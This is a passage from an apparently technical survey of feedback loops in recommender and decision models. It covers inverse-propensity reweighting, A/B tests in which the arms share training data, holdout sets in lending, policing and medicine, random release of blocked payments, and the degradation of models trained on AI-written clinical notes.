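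In the largest campaign, the uniform policy got 3.5 clicks per 1,000 showings and Thompson sampling got 5.0. With 300,000 Thompson sampling records, inverse-propensity weighting estimated the uniform policy's click rate with a typical error of 0.49 clicks per 1,000, or 14% of the true rate. With 10,000 records, the error was 1.9, larger than the difference between the two policies. Based on sampling error alone, about 14,000 records from the uniform policy itself would have been as precise as the 300,000 reweighted records.

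Doubly robust methods can reduce the error by using a model to predict the outcomes and applying the weights only to the model's mistakes, so a large weight adds less error when the prediction is good. The best version in the ZOZOTOWN test also shrank extreme weights, which reduced the error from 0.49 to 0.32 with 300,000 records. With 10,000 records, the best method varied between campaigns, and Saito and colleagues found no reliable way to choose one in advance.

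Even perfect propensities don't guarantee a good estimate. Zhang and colleagues simulated a platform where they knew every propensity, but where ordinary and random showings overlapped very little. The effective sample size was 5.3% of the log, and in the worst category it averaged about nine records. Weighting by the true propensities gave an error of 0.052, while subtracting each user's average gave 0.021. The simpler method is biased, but here its bias added less error than the noise from the weights. Collecting five times as many records per user roughly halved the error of the weighted estimate.

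### Filters, lists and very large catalogues

Most recommenders choose in several stages, and a propensity recorded at one stage may be wrong for the system as a whole. Suppose the two-song ranker selects B 2.5% of the time, but a later filter blocks B in 40% of those cases and plays A instead, so B's real propensity is 1.5%. If the log records 2.5%, the estimate for the even policy falls from 11% to about 8.7%. Joachims and colleagues warn that safety filters cause this kind of bias and that it may be hard to measure. In this case the error is detectable, because the mean weight would be about 0.8 rather than 1.

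Earlier stages can remove support altogether. A post that never reached the candidate list would have a propensity of zero even if LinkedIn's ranker chose at random among the candidates. A team that calculates support only over the candidates will miss any narrowing in the stage that selects them, so it should also track how much of the catalogue appears on any candidate list.

Some exploration methods make propensities hard to calculate. Under Thompson sampling, an item's propensity is the chance that its random draw is the highest. Saito and colleagues estimated these chances by simulating the policy many times with its recorded parameters. Joachims and colleagues note that such approximations can bias the results. They add that methods like this usually settle on one choice, so a team that wants useful logs has to stop updating the policy or keep a minimum amount of exploration.

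There are many more possible choices when a system recommends a list instead of a single item. Five songs can be chosen from ten and ordered in 30,240 ways, so a uniform policy would show any particular list about once in 30,000 requests. Saito and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a click depends only on the product and its position. They can then consider 80 products for each of ZOZOTOWN's three positions, instead of nearly 500,000 possible displays. They acknowledge that the assumption fails if a product looks better or worse beside its neighbours.

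Another way to get more from the same log is to ignore differences that users can't see. On Bing, many different scores produced the same set of ads, so Bottou and colleagues compared the probabilities of the displayed ads under the old and new policies instead of the probabilities of the scores. This made the weights less extreme and greatly extended the range of changes they could evaluate. The method works for clicks because users see the ads and not the scores, but revenue also depends on prices that the scores help set.

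Catalogue size is harder to overcome. KuaiRand's 1.2 million random showings average 156 for each of the 7,583 videos shown at random. Spread over the 32 million videos in the ordinary log, the same number would give one showing for every 27 videos. Uniform exploration of a catalogue that large can reveal how a typical neglected video or a large category of them performs, but not which individual videos deserve more exposure.

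Generative recommenders write out an item's identifier piece by piece. If the system samples each piece at random, the identifier's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so three pieces with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a propensity of 1%. But if the system always keeps the most probable identifier, that item's propensity is 1, however low the model's probability for it, and every other item's is 0. Discarding invalid results also changes propensities. If 4% of the probability in a given situation goes to films outside the catalogue and the system redraws until it gets a film in the catalogue, each of those films has a propensity equal to its original probability divided by 0.96. The log therefore needs the probabilities that apply after sampling rules and filters, or enough detail to reconstruct them.

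## Experiments in which each arm trains on its own data

Reweighting a log shows how people would respond to a different policy, but not what the system would learn from those responses over several rounds of retraining. To find that out, a team usually runs an A/B test, in which it randomly divides users into two groups, called arms, gives each arm a different version of the system and compares the results. This works badly for feedback loops because both versions usually train on data pooled from both arms.

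### How pooled training hides the loop

Suppose the two-song app tests its greedy version against a version that uses 5% of its traffic to explore. Each gets half the listeners. Both start from the trial in which A looked better, although A's true click rate is 10% and B's is 12%.

If each version trained only on its own listeners' clicks, the greedy one would keep playing A and get a click rate of 10%. The exploring one would also collect clicks on B, end up playing it 97.5% of the time and get 11.95%, so exploration would raise the click rate by almost two percentage points.

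If both arms train on a pooled log, the exploring arm's showings of B correct the estimate for both. The greedy arm then switches to B too, and gets the full 12% because it no longer shows A. It beats the exploring arm by 0.05 points, so the company would launch the greedy version, which would do well until some new song had an unlucky start.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025) proved in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that such reversals extend beyond small examples. They measure regret, the reward an algorithm loses by not always choosing the best option. When a greedy algorithm runs alone, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users. When it shares data with a standard exploring algorithm such as UCB, the greedy algorithm's regret stays below a fixed limit, while the exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing. With enough users, the greedy algorithm therefore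 looks better in the A/B test, even though the exploring algorithm performs better when each runs alone.

The general finding is that an ordinary A/B test picks the right winner if the worse algorithm explores too much, and the wrong one if that algorithm explores too little. The two-song trap comes from too little exploration, so the test is misleading in the very case where a team would want it to detect a loop.

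Li and colleagues also propose a check that companies can make while gradually increasing a new version's traffic, as many already do. If giving the apparent winner more traffic lowers the overall average result, the apparent winner is probably the worse version. In the music app, the exploring arm supplies 125 showings of B per 10,000 requests when it has half the traffic, but only 2.5 when it has 1%. A wrong estimate would then last about 50 times as long, lowering the overall click rate.

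*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports some evidence of this leakage from a test on a large recommender, and calls the resulting distortion symbiosis bias. The test assigned whole countries to each arm and promoted recently published content in the treated ones. Viewing of recent content rose more in control countries whose viewing overlapped more with that of treated countries, even though the control algorithm had not changed. Data from the treated countries probably taught the shared model which new items people liked. Countries with similar tastes might also have followed the same trends, and the paper acknowledges that its before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

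Zheng and Zhao (2025), engineers at the gaming platform Roblox, report a related pattern in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*. A redesign of thumbnails had no significant effect in two rounds of A/B tests but a positive effect after each launch. Changes to the ranking algorithm also did better after launch than in tests. Creators had updated their thumbnails to suit the new format, and items that benefited from it gained exposure, which may have brought them still more. Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes and don't explain how they separated the post-launch gains from other changes. But a test with a small treatment arm would likewise understate a harmful loop, because a version with 5% of the traffic has little influence on a shared log.

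### A separate log for each arm

In what Brennan and colleagues call a data-diverted experiment, each arm's model trains only on data from that arm's users. This removes the feedback between arms and preserves the feedback within each arm, which the team wants to measure.

Separate training also leaves each model with less data than it would have after a full launch. To adapt Brennan and colleagues' mathematical model, suppose that training on exploratory data from all users would add two points to engagement, that data from half the users would add one, and that greedy data would add nothing. The true advantage of exploratory data is then two points. With pooled training, both arms learn from the same exploratory data and gain one point, so the measured advantage is zero. With separate training, only the exploring arm gains the point, so the measured advantage is one point, half the true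 value. The shortfall would be smaller if the first half of the data added more than the second, as it often does.

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind on a short-form video platform with billions of users. One arm collected data with the existing greedy system, and the other explored by Thompson sampling. Each arm's model trained only on that arm's log. The researchers then served both models through the same greedy system to users in a separate pair of arms, so any difference in those users' experience came from the training data, not the exploration itself.

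The experiment used 5% of traffic. The model trained on exploratory data became less uncertain in its predictions, and its users were more satisfied, by a margin that kept growing over three months. The result is direct evidence that a greedy loop produced a worse model than an exploring one. It doesn't show whether the greedy model was deteriorating or improving more slowly, and it leaves out any harm to the users whose requests supplied the exploratory data.

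Measuring the benefit early would have understated it, and small arms take longer to collect enough data. With 10,000 requests a day and 5% exploration, the music app needs about eight days to show B 1,900 times, which would probably be enough to reveal B's advantage. An arm with 5% of the app's traffic would need about five months.

Arms of unequal size add a further bias. If the new version has 5% of users and the old one has 95%, the new version may do worse because it has less data. Brennan and colleagues note that a team can avoid this by making the two arms the same size and leaving everyone else out of the comparison. Both models would still have less data than in normal use. Separate arms also take more engineering work, because each needs its own log, stored model and counts of likes and plays. Zheng and Zhao say full separation may be too expensive to implement at scale.

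Separate training also makes ordinary significance tests unreliable. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, simulated a video platform that ranks videos by a weighted sum of the predicted chance that the user finishes the video and the predicted time they spend watching. The test compared two weights for the predicted chance of finishing. Si ran it 100 times with each of four ways of training the models, using 1.28 million users per run. The table gives results for one outcome, the percentage of recommended videos that are short.

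| Training data | Average error, equal arms (points) | Spread between repeats, equal arms (points) | Average error, 20% of users in treatment (points) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 4% |
| No retraining | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 6% |
| Separate | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 94% |
| Weighted (explained below) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 45% |

The false alarms come from A/A tests, in which both arms get the same version, so any significant difference is an error. When each arm trained on its own data, 94% of these tests showed a significant difference, although the target was 5%. The standard test treats users as independent, but everyone in an arm gets recommendations from the same model. Two identical systems trained on different people's data diverge by chance, and averaging over a million users doesn't remove that difference when each arm has only one model. The actual spread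 between repeats was about 15 times the standard error that the test calculated.

A team could account for this drift by training several separate copies of each version and comparing the gap between versions with the gaps between copies of the same version, but that would divide the data even further. The drift would probably be smaller on a platform as large as Su and colleagues', but a team can't tell how much smaller from a single pair of arms.

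### Splitting users and items together

Training each arm on its own logs doesn't completely isolate the arms if both recommend the same items. When an exploring arm makes an obscure song popular, the song's play count rises for everyone, the musician may release more songs, and listeners in the other arm may hear about the song from friends. Because these effects reach both arms, comparing exposure between them would leave out much of exploration's effect on the catalogue.

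Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. They randomly assigned 5% of users and 5% of videos to each arm, and users in an arm saw only that arm's videos. All of a creator's videos went to the same arm. The proportions had to match because 5% of users exploring the whole catalogue would give each video only a twentieth of the exploration it would get after a full launch.

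The control arm used the existing greedy system. The treatment arm reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos and filled the rest in the usual way. The researchers measured the "discoverable corpus", the number of videos that received more than X positive interactions within a set period after exploration ended. A video left exploration once it had reached a fixed number of positive interactions, and only later interactions counted, so the reserved slots couldn't raise the measure directly.

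| Positive interactions after exploration | Period | Increase in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The increases of about 50% at the higher levels suggest that the greedy system had been missing potential hits as well as videos with a small audience. The gap in the seven-day measures also widened over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the exploring arm making more videos that found an audience. This feedback acts through the supply of items, so a test with a shared catalogue would spread it over both arms.

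The paper describes separate training logs only for the data-diverted test, so it is unclear whether this experiment also separated the feedback through model training. If the two arms' rankers trained on pooled data, the greedy arm would have benefited from the other arm's data, and the figures would understate the difference between them.

The researchers separately tested whether a larger discoverable catalogue is better for users. For four weeks, they hid a random share of the catalogue from each user in a treatment arm, while a control arm kept all of it. Each arm had 5% of traffic. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly linearly as the discoverable catalogue shrank, and the drop grew over time.

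This test didn't involve a separate feedback loop. It also removed videos at random, including established favourites, whereas exploration adds videos the system had neglected. Su and colleagues infer that a larger discoverable catalogue would raise satisfaction, but they warn that the linear relationship might hold only over a certain range and that the benefit could level off.

If people are less satisfied when some videos are missing, as the same result suggests, then splitting the catalogue worsens the service in both arms, because users can see only 5% of the videos. The design is therefore better suited to measuring what happens to items than how satisfied users would be after a launch.

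Su and colleagues also tested a subtler exploring system that adds uncertainty to the ranking scores. In an experiment that split both users and items, it increased the number of videos that passed 100 interactions within a week by 5.3% and the number that passed 1,000 by 5.7%. In an ordinary six-week A/B test with 0.3% of traffic in each arm, the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily. An arm that small can hardly have changed a shared model, so this gain probably came from what users saw, such as fresher videos and new topics, rather than from better training data.

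Assigning whole groups of similar users to the same arm, as in the country test, is a less drastic way to reduce leakage. Brennan and colleagues compared it with the other designs in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, pooled training made the estimated rate at which people accepted an algorithm's recommendations almost ten times too high. All three alternatives reduced the error in the estimated difference between algorithms. Splitting both users and items reduced it most and grouping users reduced it least, though the order depended on the simulation's settings. Grouping did not deprive either arm of data or items, but its estimates were less precise.

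### Reusing data from the other arm

Some researchers have looked for a compromise in which each model learns from the other arm's records without inheriting its influence. Si's weighted training uses a second model to estimate the probability G(x) that a record with features x came from the treatment arm. If p is the share of users in that arm, the record gets a weight of

G(x)/p for the treatment model, and (1 − G(x))/(1 − p) for the control model

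These are importance weights, like those used to reweight a log. Suppose the two arms of the music app are equal in size, and the treatment arm plays B 97.5% of the time while the control arm plays it 2.5%. A pooled log of 10,000 showings then contains 5,000 of each song. For the control model, each record of B gets a weight of 0.05 and each record of A gets 1.95. The weighted log is equivalent to 250 showings of B and 9,750 of A, which is the control arm's own mix.

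In Si's simulation, weighting nearly eliminated the average error, and its results varied much less between repeats than those of separate training. Its false-alarm rate was 9% for watch time and 11% for finishing rates, but 45% for the share of short videos.

Weighting restores the mix of items but doesn't reproduce the scarcity of data, which is the problem in the two-song trap. If the app estimates each song's click rate separately, giving every record of B the same low weight leaves B's average unchanged. The control model's estimate of B would then rest on 5,000 showings, though its own arm supplied only 125 and a full launch would have supplied 250. If the control arm never played B, those records should get a weight of exactly zero, but if the classifier predicts even a small positive number, the control model would still learn from them. Weighted training is therefore better suited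 to tests where the arms show different mixes of well-known items than to tests of whether a system neglects items it has little data on.

A simpler approach is to discard the most misleading records. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Dable, a South Korean advertising company that bids for ad space in automated auctions. A record from the old model enters the new model's training data only if the new model would have ranked the same ad highly enough and bid nearly as much for the space.

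In a simulation, the researchers compared each model's choices with those of a reference model that served all the traffic and trained only on the data it generated. When each arm trained on its own data, the difference from the reference was about an eighth of what it was with pooled data. The best filter, which kept only about a fifth of the other arm's records, reduced the difference further.

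They then ran a live test with one advertiser. For two days the new model handled all the traffic, which gave them a reference free of the old model's influence. For the next two days the old and new models each handled half, which produced the mixed log. For the last three days, five frozen models each got a fifth of the traffic. The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.6 for the reference model, 9.7 for the pooled model, 10.7 for the model trained on its own arm's data, and 20.0 and 24.9 for the two filtered models.

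Separating the data appeared to barely help and filtering appeared to help a lot, but the confidence intervals are very wide. The reference's value could plausibly have been anywhere from 13 to 32, and one filtered model's from 11 to 131. The reference also trained on data from different days, which may account for part of the gap. Because all five models were frozen during the comparison, the test measured the effect of one contaminated training set, not the effect of a loop through repeated retraining.

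### Field experiments on recommendation and diversity

The best-known field experiments on diversity randomise what people see but don't compare systems that each train on their own arm's data, so they measure the effect of recommendation rather than the effect of the feedback loop.

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, studied 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products at a large North American retailer. They compared shoppers who saw no recommendations with shoppers who saw recommendations from collaborative filters, which suggest items that other people viewed or bought together. The filters reduced the diversity of sales across the shop, and filters based on purchases reduced it more than filters based on views. The variety of products each person bought stayed the same or rose slightly.

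Neither comparison isolates the effect of retraining, whichever data the filters learned from, because neither compares a filter with a frozen copy of itself. The experiment does show that recommendations can concentrate sales, which is one link in a degenerate loop because a later model would learn from those sales.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found the opposite pattern for podcasts on Spotify. Their experiment ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 and included 852,937 premium subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts. In the treatment arm, a model chose the podcasts for each user based largely on the music the user played. In the control arm, they were the most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

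Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%, from about 0.08 to 0.10 per user, mainly because more people tried a podcast. Those who did played a narrower range of categories, with entropy 11.5% lower than in the control arm, but they differed more from one another, by 6.0% on the paper's measure.

Personalisation also changed who became a podcast listener, so the fall in individual diversity may not mean that the same people listened less diversely. People who try a single podcast have low entropy, and the treatment arm may have attracted more of them. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect for people who would have listened in either arm, and found a fall among them too. That estimate relies on further statistical assumptions about who those people were.

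The choice of control may explain much of the disagreement with Lee and Hosanagar. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, whereas Spotify's saw popular podcasts, which tend to make people's listening alike. Replacing a popularity list with personalized recommendations can easily make an audience's listening more varied, even if it is more concentrated in both cases than it would be without recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar also counted products, while the Spotify study counted categories.

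The Spotify experiment couldn't measure a feedback loop because the model never trained on users' responses to its recommendations. Spotify chose all the recommendations using data from before the experiment and never updated them, and the recommendation row disappeared once a user had played or followed any podcast.

The row appeared on the home page, but streams that began elsewhere rose by 10.5%, and the categories people played there were slightly less varied. This is relevant to loops because those streams would look like unprompted choices in a training log, although some were probably further plays of a podcast that the user had first found in the row.

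### Long-term holdbacks

A holdback is a small group of users whom a company keeps off a new system for months or longer while everyone else gets it. In principle, the company can then measure effects that build up too slowly for a two-week test.

Spotify had such groups during the podcast experiment. According to a later version of the paper by Holtz and colleagues, Spotify sorted its users into 10,000 fixed buckets and kept some of them out of all home page experiments. Users in the held-out buckets did not see the podcast row, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The experiment used 86 other buckets for treatment and 94 for control. Everyone in a bucket had been through the same earlier experiments, so the researchers calculated uncertainty by bucket instead of treating each user as independent.

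Once the experiment ended, people on average quickly went back to listening to podcasts as they would have without the personalised row. This is reassuring, but the recommendations ran for only two weeks and never adapted to the listener. The effects of a system that had spent a year retraining on behaviour it influenced might be harder to reverse.

People held back from new experiments are still in the feedback loop if their model trains on everyone's data. Their recommendations will narrow along with the rest, and the comparison will show too small a difference. The holdback can also affect everyone else's recommendations. If 5% of listeners keep an exploring version of the two-song app while the others get a greedy one, and both versions train on a pooled log, the holdback adds about 12 showings of B for every 10,000 requests. Those showings slowly repair the loop the holdback was meant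 to measure.

Giving the holdback its own training data would prevent this, but its model would then have to learn from a small fraction of the traffic for as long as the comparison lasted. The company would also have to keep an old system running and give some customers what it believes is worse service. After a year of launches, the gap between the holdback and everyone else would reflect all the changes made in that time, not just the feedback loop.

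A holdback of users also can't protect the supply of items. If musicians stop releasing songs because the app ignores them, listeners in both groups lose those songs, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the loss.

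## Systems whose decisions hide the outcome

When a model approves loans, blocks payments, directs police patrols or prompts medical treatment, its decisions can determine whether anyone learns the outcome. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a payment company never finds out if a payment it blocked was legitimate. By contrast, a music app that rarely plays a song can find out what listeners think of it by playing it tomorrow, losing only a few clicks.

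Selective labels are outcomes that can be observed only in cases where a decision allowed it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example, since a court can see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the defendant is released. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long known a version of this problem as verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already look ill, a model's accuracy among tested patients can differ greatly from its accuracy among all patients who come in.

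*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes how this becomes a feedback loop. A lender approves applicants whose scores are above a threshold and sees outcomes only for them. If the lender retrains its model on only those outcomes, the old threshold determines which applicants the new model can learn from.

### A lender that loses sight of good borrowers

A small lender gets 1,000 applications a year, 800 from employees and 200 from self-employed people. Each repaid loan earns 100 and each default loses 900, so the lender breaks even if 90% of borrowers repay. The true repayment rates are 96% for employees and 92% for the self-employed, so both groups are worth lending to.

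In the first year, the lender approves everyone. Employees repay at their usual rate, but by chance only 178 of the self-employed (89%) repay. A group of this size with a true repayment rate of 92% would fall below 90% about one year in eight. The retrained model refuses all self-employed applicants from then on.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed applicants approved | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
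| Loans repaid | 946 of 1,000 | 768 of 800 |
| Accuracy among approved applicants | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Profit | 46,000 | 48,000 |
| Correct decisions among all applicants | 94.6% | 78.4% |

The last row counts a refusal as correct if the applicant would have defaulted. The lender can't calculate it in the second year because it has no record of whether the 200 people it refused would have repaid, and 184 of them would have. Both figures it can calculate have improved. Yet approving everyone would earn 52,000 in an average year, so the lender is giving up 4,000 a year, and no new loan can correct its estimate of 89%.

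This kind of distortion also occurs in real credit data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research showing that testing a lending model on approved applicants systematically misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

One early warning sign is the approval rate for self-employed applicants, which falls from 100% to 0% as soon as the new model goes live, long before its first loans come due. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a lender can measure approval rates by group directly, because they don't depend on the missing outcomes. But the rate would also fall if the self-employed really were bad risks. And if self-employed people hear that the lender refuses them and stop applying, they will disappear from the approval figures too.

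If the lender instead used a model to fill in the missing outcomes, it would repeat the mistake in this example. A model trained on the first year's loans would predict that 178 of the 200 refused applicants would have repaid, which again puts the group below the break-even rate.

### Police patrols and the crime they discover

In predictive policing, a department sends officers where its model predicts crime, and the officers record the crime they find there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls these records "discovered" incidents, to distinguish them from incidents that residents report.

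An urn model illustrates the feedback loop in predictive policing. In the model, a city has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each past incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day, the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. An area with more recorded crime therefore gets more visits, which produce more records.

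If the two areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely. The department could end up sending 90% of its patrols to one area only because of early luck. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100% with probability 1.

That limit can take a very long time to reach. If both areas start with the same large number of records, B still gets only about 65% of patrols after its records have grown a thousandfold, well above its 52% share of crime but far from 100%. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more. It is also faster when the department discards old records, because each new record then has more influence.

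Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using historical incident counts and estimates of drug use. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols. When only discovered incidents added balls to the urn, and the urn lost 1% of its balls at random each day, that area's share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days. Giving equal weight to residents' reports greatly reduced the error, because reports come in regardless of where the police are. The paper's formula then gives a long-run share of about 60%, assuming that people report crime at its true rate in both areas.

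The urn has the same flaw as the citation recommender that counted citations without dividing by recommendations. The proposed correction discards some of the discovered incidents before training. If the department sends 90% of patrols to A and 10% to B, it drops each discovered incident in A with probability 90% and each one in B with probability 10%. With equal crime rates, the two areas then contribute equally to the training data. This is a variant of inverse-propensity weighting and likewise can't help with an area the police never visit. It also wastes data, since the department in this example would keep only 18% of the discovered incidents.

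The correction is a filter that requires no change to the prediction software. The researchers tested it with PredPol, a commercial system that treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. In 300 simulated year-long runs, PredPol's predictions fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct ratio, but they fluctuated around that ratio when the filter was added.

These are simulations, and the correction depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search more people per visit in one area, that area will still look more dangerous after the correction. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime data are skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solution might fail as a result.

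### Treatments that make patients look safe

A hospital usually sees what happens to its patients, but it can't see what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

Suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk of a complication, which treatment would reduce to 10%. Doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The first model correctly predicts 50%, so doctors treat these patients, and only 10% have the complication. A model retrained on those records predicts 10%, because the records reflect the treatment that the first model prompted. Doctors then stop treating these patients, and the complication rate returns to 50%.

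Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated this problem in intensive care. They used 130,000 admissions at two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to Belli (2023) in *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*. The simulations covered three cases: retraining a model after using it, building a new model when another is already in use, and using two models at once. In these simulations, using the models changed the patient data in ways that made the models perform worse.

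The two-model cases are hidden loops of the kind Google's engineers described. If a model that predicts kidney injury prompts early treatment that also saves lives, a model that predicts death will learn to underestimate the danger of kidney injury's warning signs. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* quotes a warning that "any naively deployed model can disrupt the function of current and future models".

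Retraining can still be useful. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed emergency records from 2018 to 2023 and found that retraining every six months raised an admission-prediction model's AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. The predictions do not seem to have influenced those patients' care, so this result shows the benefit of fresh data without a feedback loop. A hospital that acts on its model's predictions would get this benefit along with the bias that the loop introduces.

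### Holdout sets for updating a model

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose giving doctors no risk score for a random group of patients. Doctors treat these patients according to standard practice. The hospital trains the next model only on this group, so the old score can't have affected the outcomes. This differs from the long-term holdbacks described earlier, which were mainly meant to compare users' experience.

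Patients who got a score but no treatment can't replace a random holdout set. Many went untreated because their scores were low, and others because a doctor noticed something that isn't in the records.

A larger holdout set makes the next model more accurate but leaves more patients without a score. For a population of N patients and a holdout set of n, the total cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n)

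where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. If k₂ falls quickly at first and then levels off, there is a best size in between. Under the paper's main assumption about how fast errors shrink, that size grows with the square root of N, so a population four times as large needs a holdout set only twice as large.

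The paper's worked example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors can give aspirin to women at high risk. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method estimated the best holdout size at 10,271 (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438) and another at 13,313, both about 3% of the total. By the paper's figures, going without the score would lead to roughly 15 to 30 extra cases among 10,271 women.

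These numbers are only illustrative. The researchers didn't have the original patient data, so they used synthetic records to estimate how the score improves with more data. Also, in their formulas aspirin prevents 63% of cases among treated women, although the estimate they cite is 37%.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, if risks drift over time and better scores lead to better care, the total cost of never updating a risk model, or of retraining it on treated patients, grows at least in proportion to the population. The total cost grows more slowly if the model is updated often enough using suitable holdout sets of patients treated without the score. In practice, doctors may learn which patients the score tends to flag and apply that knowledge to holdout patients. Assigning each doctor to either holdout patients or scored patients would reduce this leakage.

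An ordinary clinical trial is a poor substitute for this continuing supply of data. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that a trial can take a year or more, by which time the hospital may have replaced the model. There is little evidence from live systems. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* describes retraining as standard practice in other industries but much less studied in medicine.

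### Letting some blocked payments through

Payment companies can use a form of exploration traffic by letting through a small random share of the payments that the model would block, recording the probability of release, and waiting to see which turn out to be fraudulent. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's talk about fraud detection at Stripe, is a well-known account of the practice.

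Suppose a model would block 1,000 payments in a week, and the company releases each with probability 5%. Of the 50 it releases, 20 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 that the model would have blocked, so the company estimates that 400 of the 1,000 were fraudulent and 600 were honest. With only 50 payments, the estimated fraud rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but the company can combine several weeks of data to reduce it.

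Without these releases, the company has no good way to label blocked payments for retraining. If it labels them all as fraudulent, the next model learns to repeat the last one's decisions. If it labels them as honest because no customer disputed them, the next model learns that the most suspicious payments are safe. If it leaves them out, the next model has no recent examples of the payments it most needs to judge.

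Releasing fraudulent payments costs money, so a company might release 20% of borderline payments but only 1% of the most suspicious. Each payment released from the most suspicious group then gets a weight of 100, which makes the estimate less stable.

The released payments can also give early warning that the model is turning away more good customers. The share that proves honest might rise from 40% to 60% over a few months, even if the fraud rate among ordinary approved payments hasn't changed. The company may have to wait weeks for each measurement, because customers can take that long to dispute a payment.

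Random release would help the small lender much more slowly. Raising the group's estimated repayment rate from 89% to 90% would take about 100 more loans repaid at the true rate. Approving a random 5% of self-employed applicants would produce ten loans a year, so this would take about ten years, plus the time for the last loans to come due. Approving a random half of them would produce the 100 loans in one year. Because these borrowers are in fact profitable, the larger experiment would cost nothing on average, but the lender can't know that beforehand.

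### Models that learn from AI-written medical notes

When a doctor accepts an AI-written note, nobody learns what the doctor would have written without it. If hospitals use such notes to train later models, the AI's omissions can become part of the training data.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested an extreme form of this loop. They trained a language model on real clinical notes and had it write synthetic ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on those synthetic notes, had it write more, and repeated the process for four generations. Resetting the model each time ensured that any decline came from the data.

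They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The table gives their results for a set of 790 clinical documents.

| Generation | Distinct words as a share of all words | Distinct medical terms | Perplexity on authentic notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic notes (baseline) | 0.042 | 656 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 464 | 81 |
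| 2 | 0.040 | 379 | 214 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 303 | 440 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 222 | 787 |

In the first generation, the general measure of word variety rose by 65%, while the number of medical terms fell by 29% and perplexity on authentic notes more than quadrupled. A team that monitored only word variety would have seen an improvement at first. On eye-clinic notes, a larger model's vocabulary more than tripled over the four generations as irrelevant words accumulated.

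A separate experiment with chest X-ray reports shows that test data from the same loop can hide a model's decline. By the fourth generation, the model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own output, so it could predict nearly every word. On authentic reports, its average perplexity was 211.5, about 39 times the original level. It did well on its own text because that text had become repetitive, with a vocabulary that shrank from 6,025 words to 62.

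Perplexity doesn't measure clinical quality, but the researchers also tested a model that writes reports from real X-ray images. The share of reports that gave false reassurance despite a serious finding rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Some of the paper's other results are hard to reconcile. In one analysis, detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, while in another the model reported a collapsed lung in 95% of all images.

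The conditions were also much harsher than in a hospital, where doctors still write or edit many notes. When 25% of each generation's training data was authentic, perplexity on authentic X-ray reports rose from about 5.4 to 8.2, instead of to 211.5. He and colleagues recommend permanently labelling AI-generated text in medical records and keeping a minimum share of verified human-written notes in the training data. A set of notes written without AI would also give hospitals test data that the loop can't contaminate.

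### Which diagnostics carry over from recommenders

Random release and holdout sets transfer well because they produce outcomes that the model's decisions would otherwise hide or alter. Random release suits decisions that block an outcome, such as refusing a loan, while a holdout set suits decisions that change the outcome, such as treating a patient.

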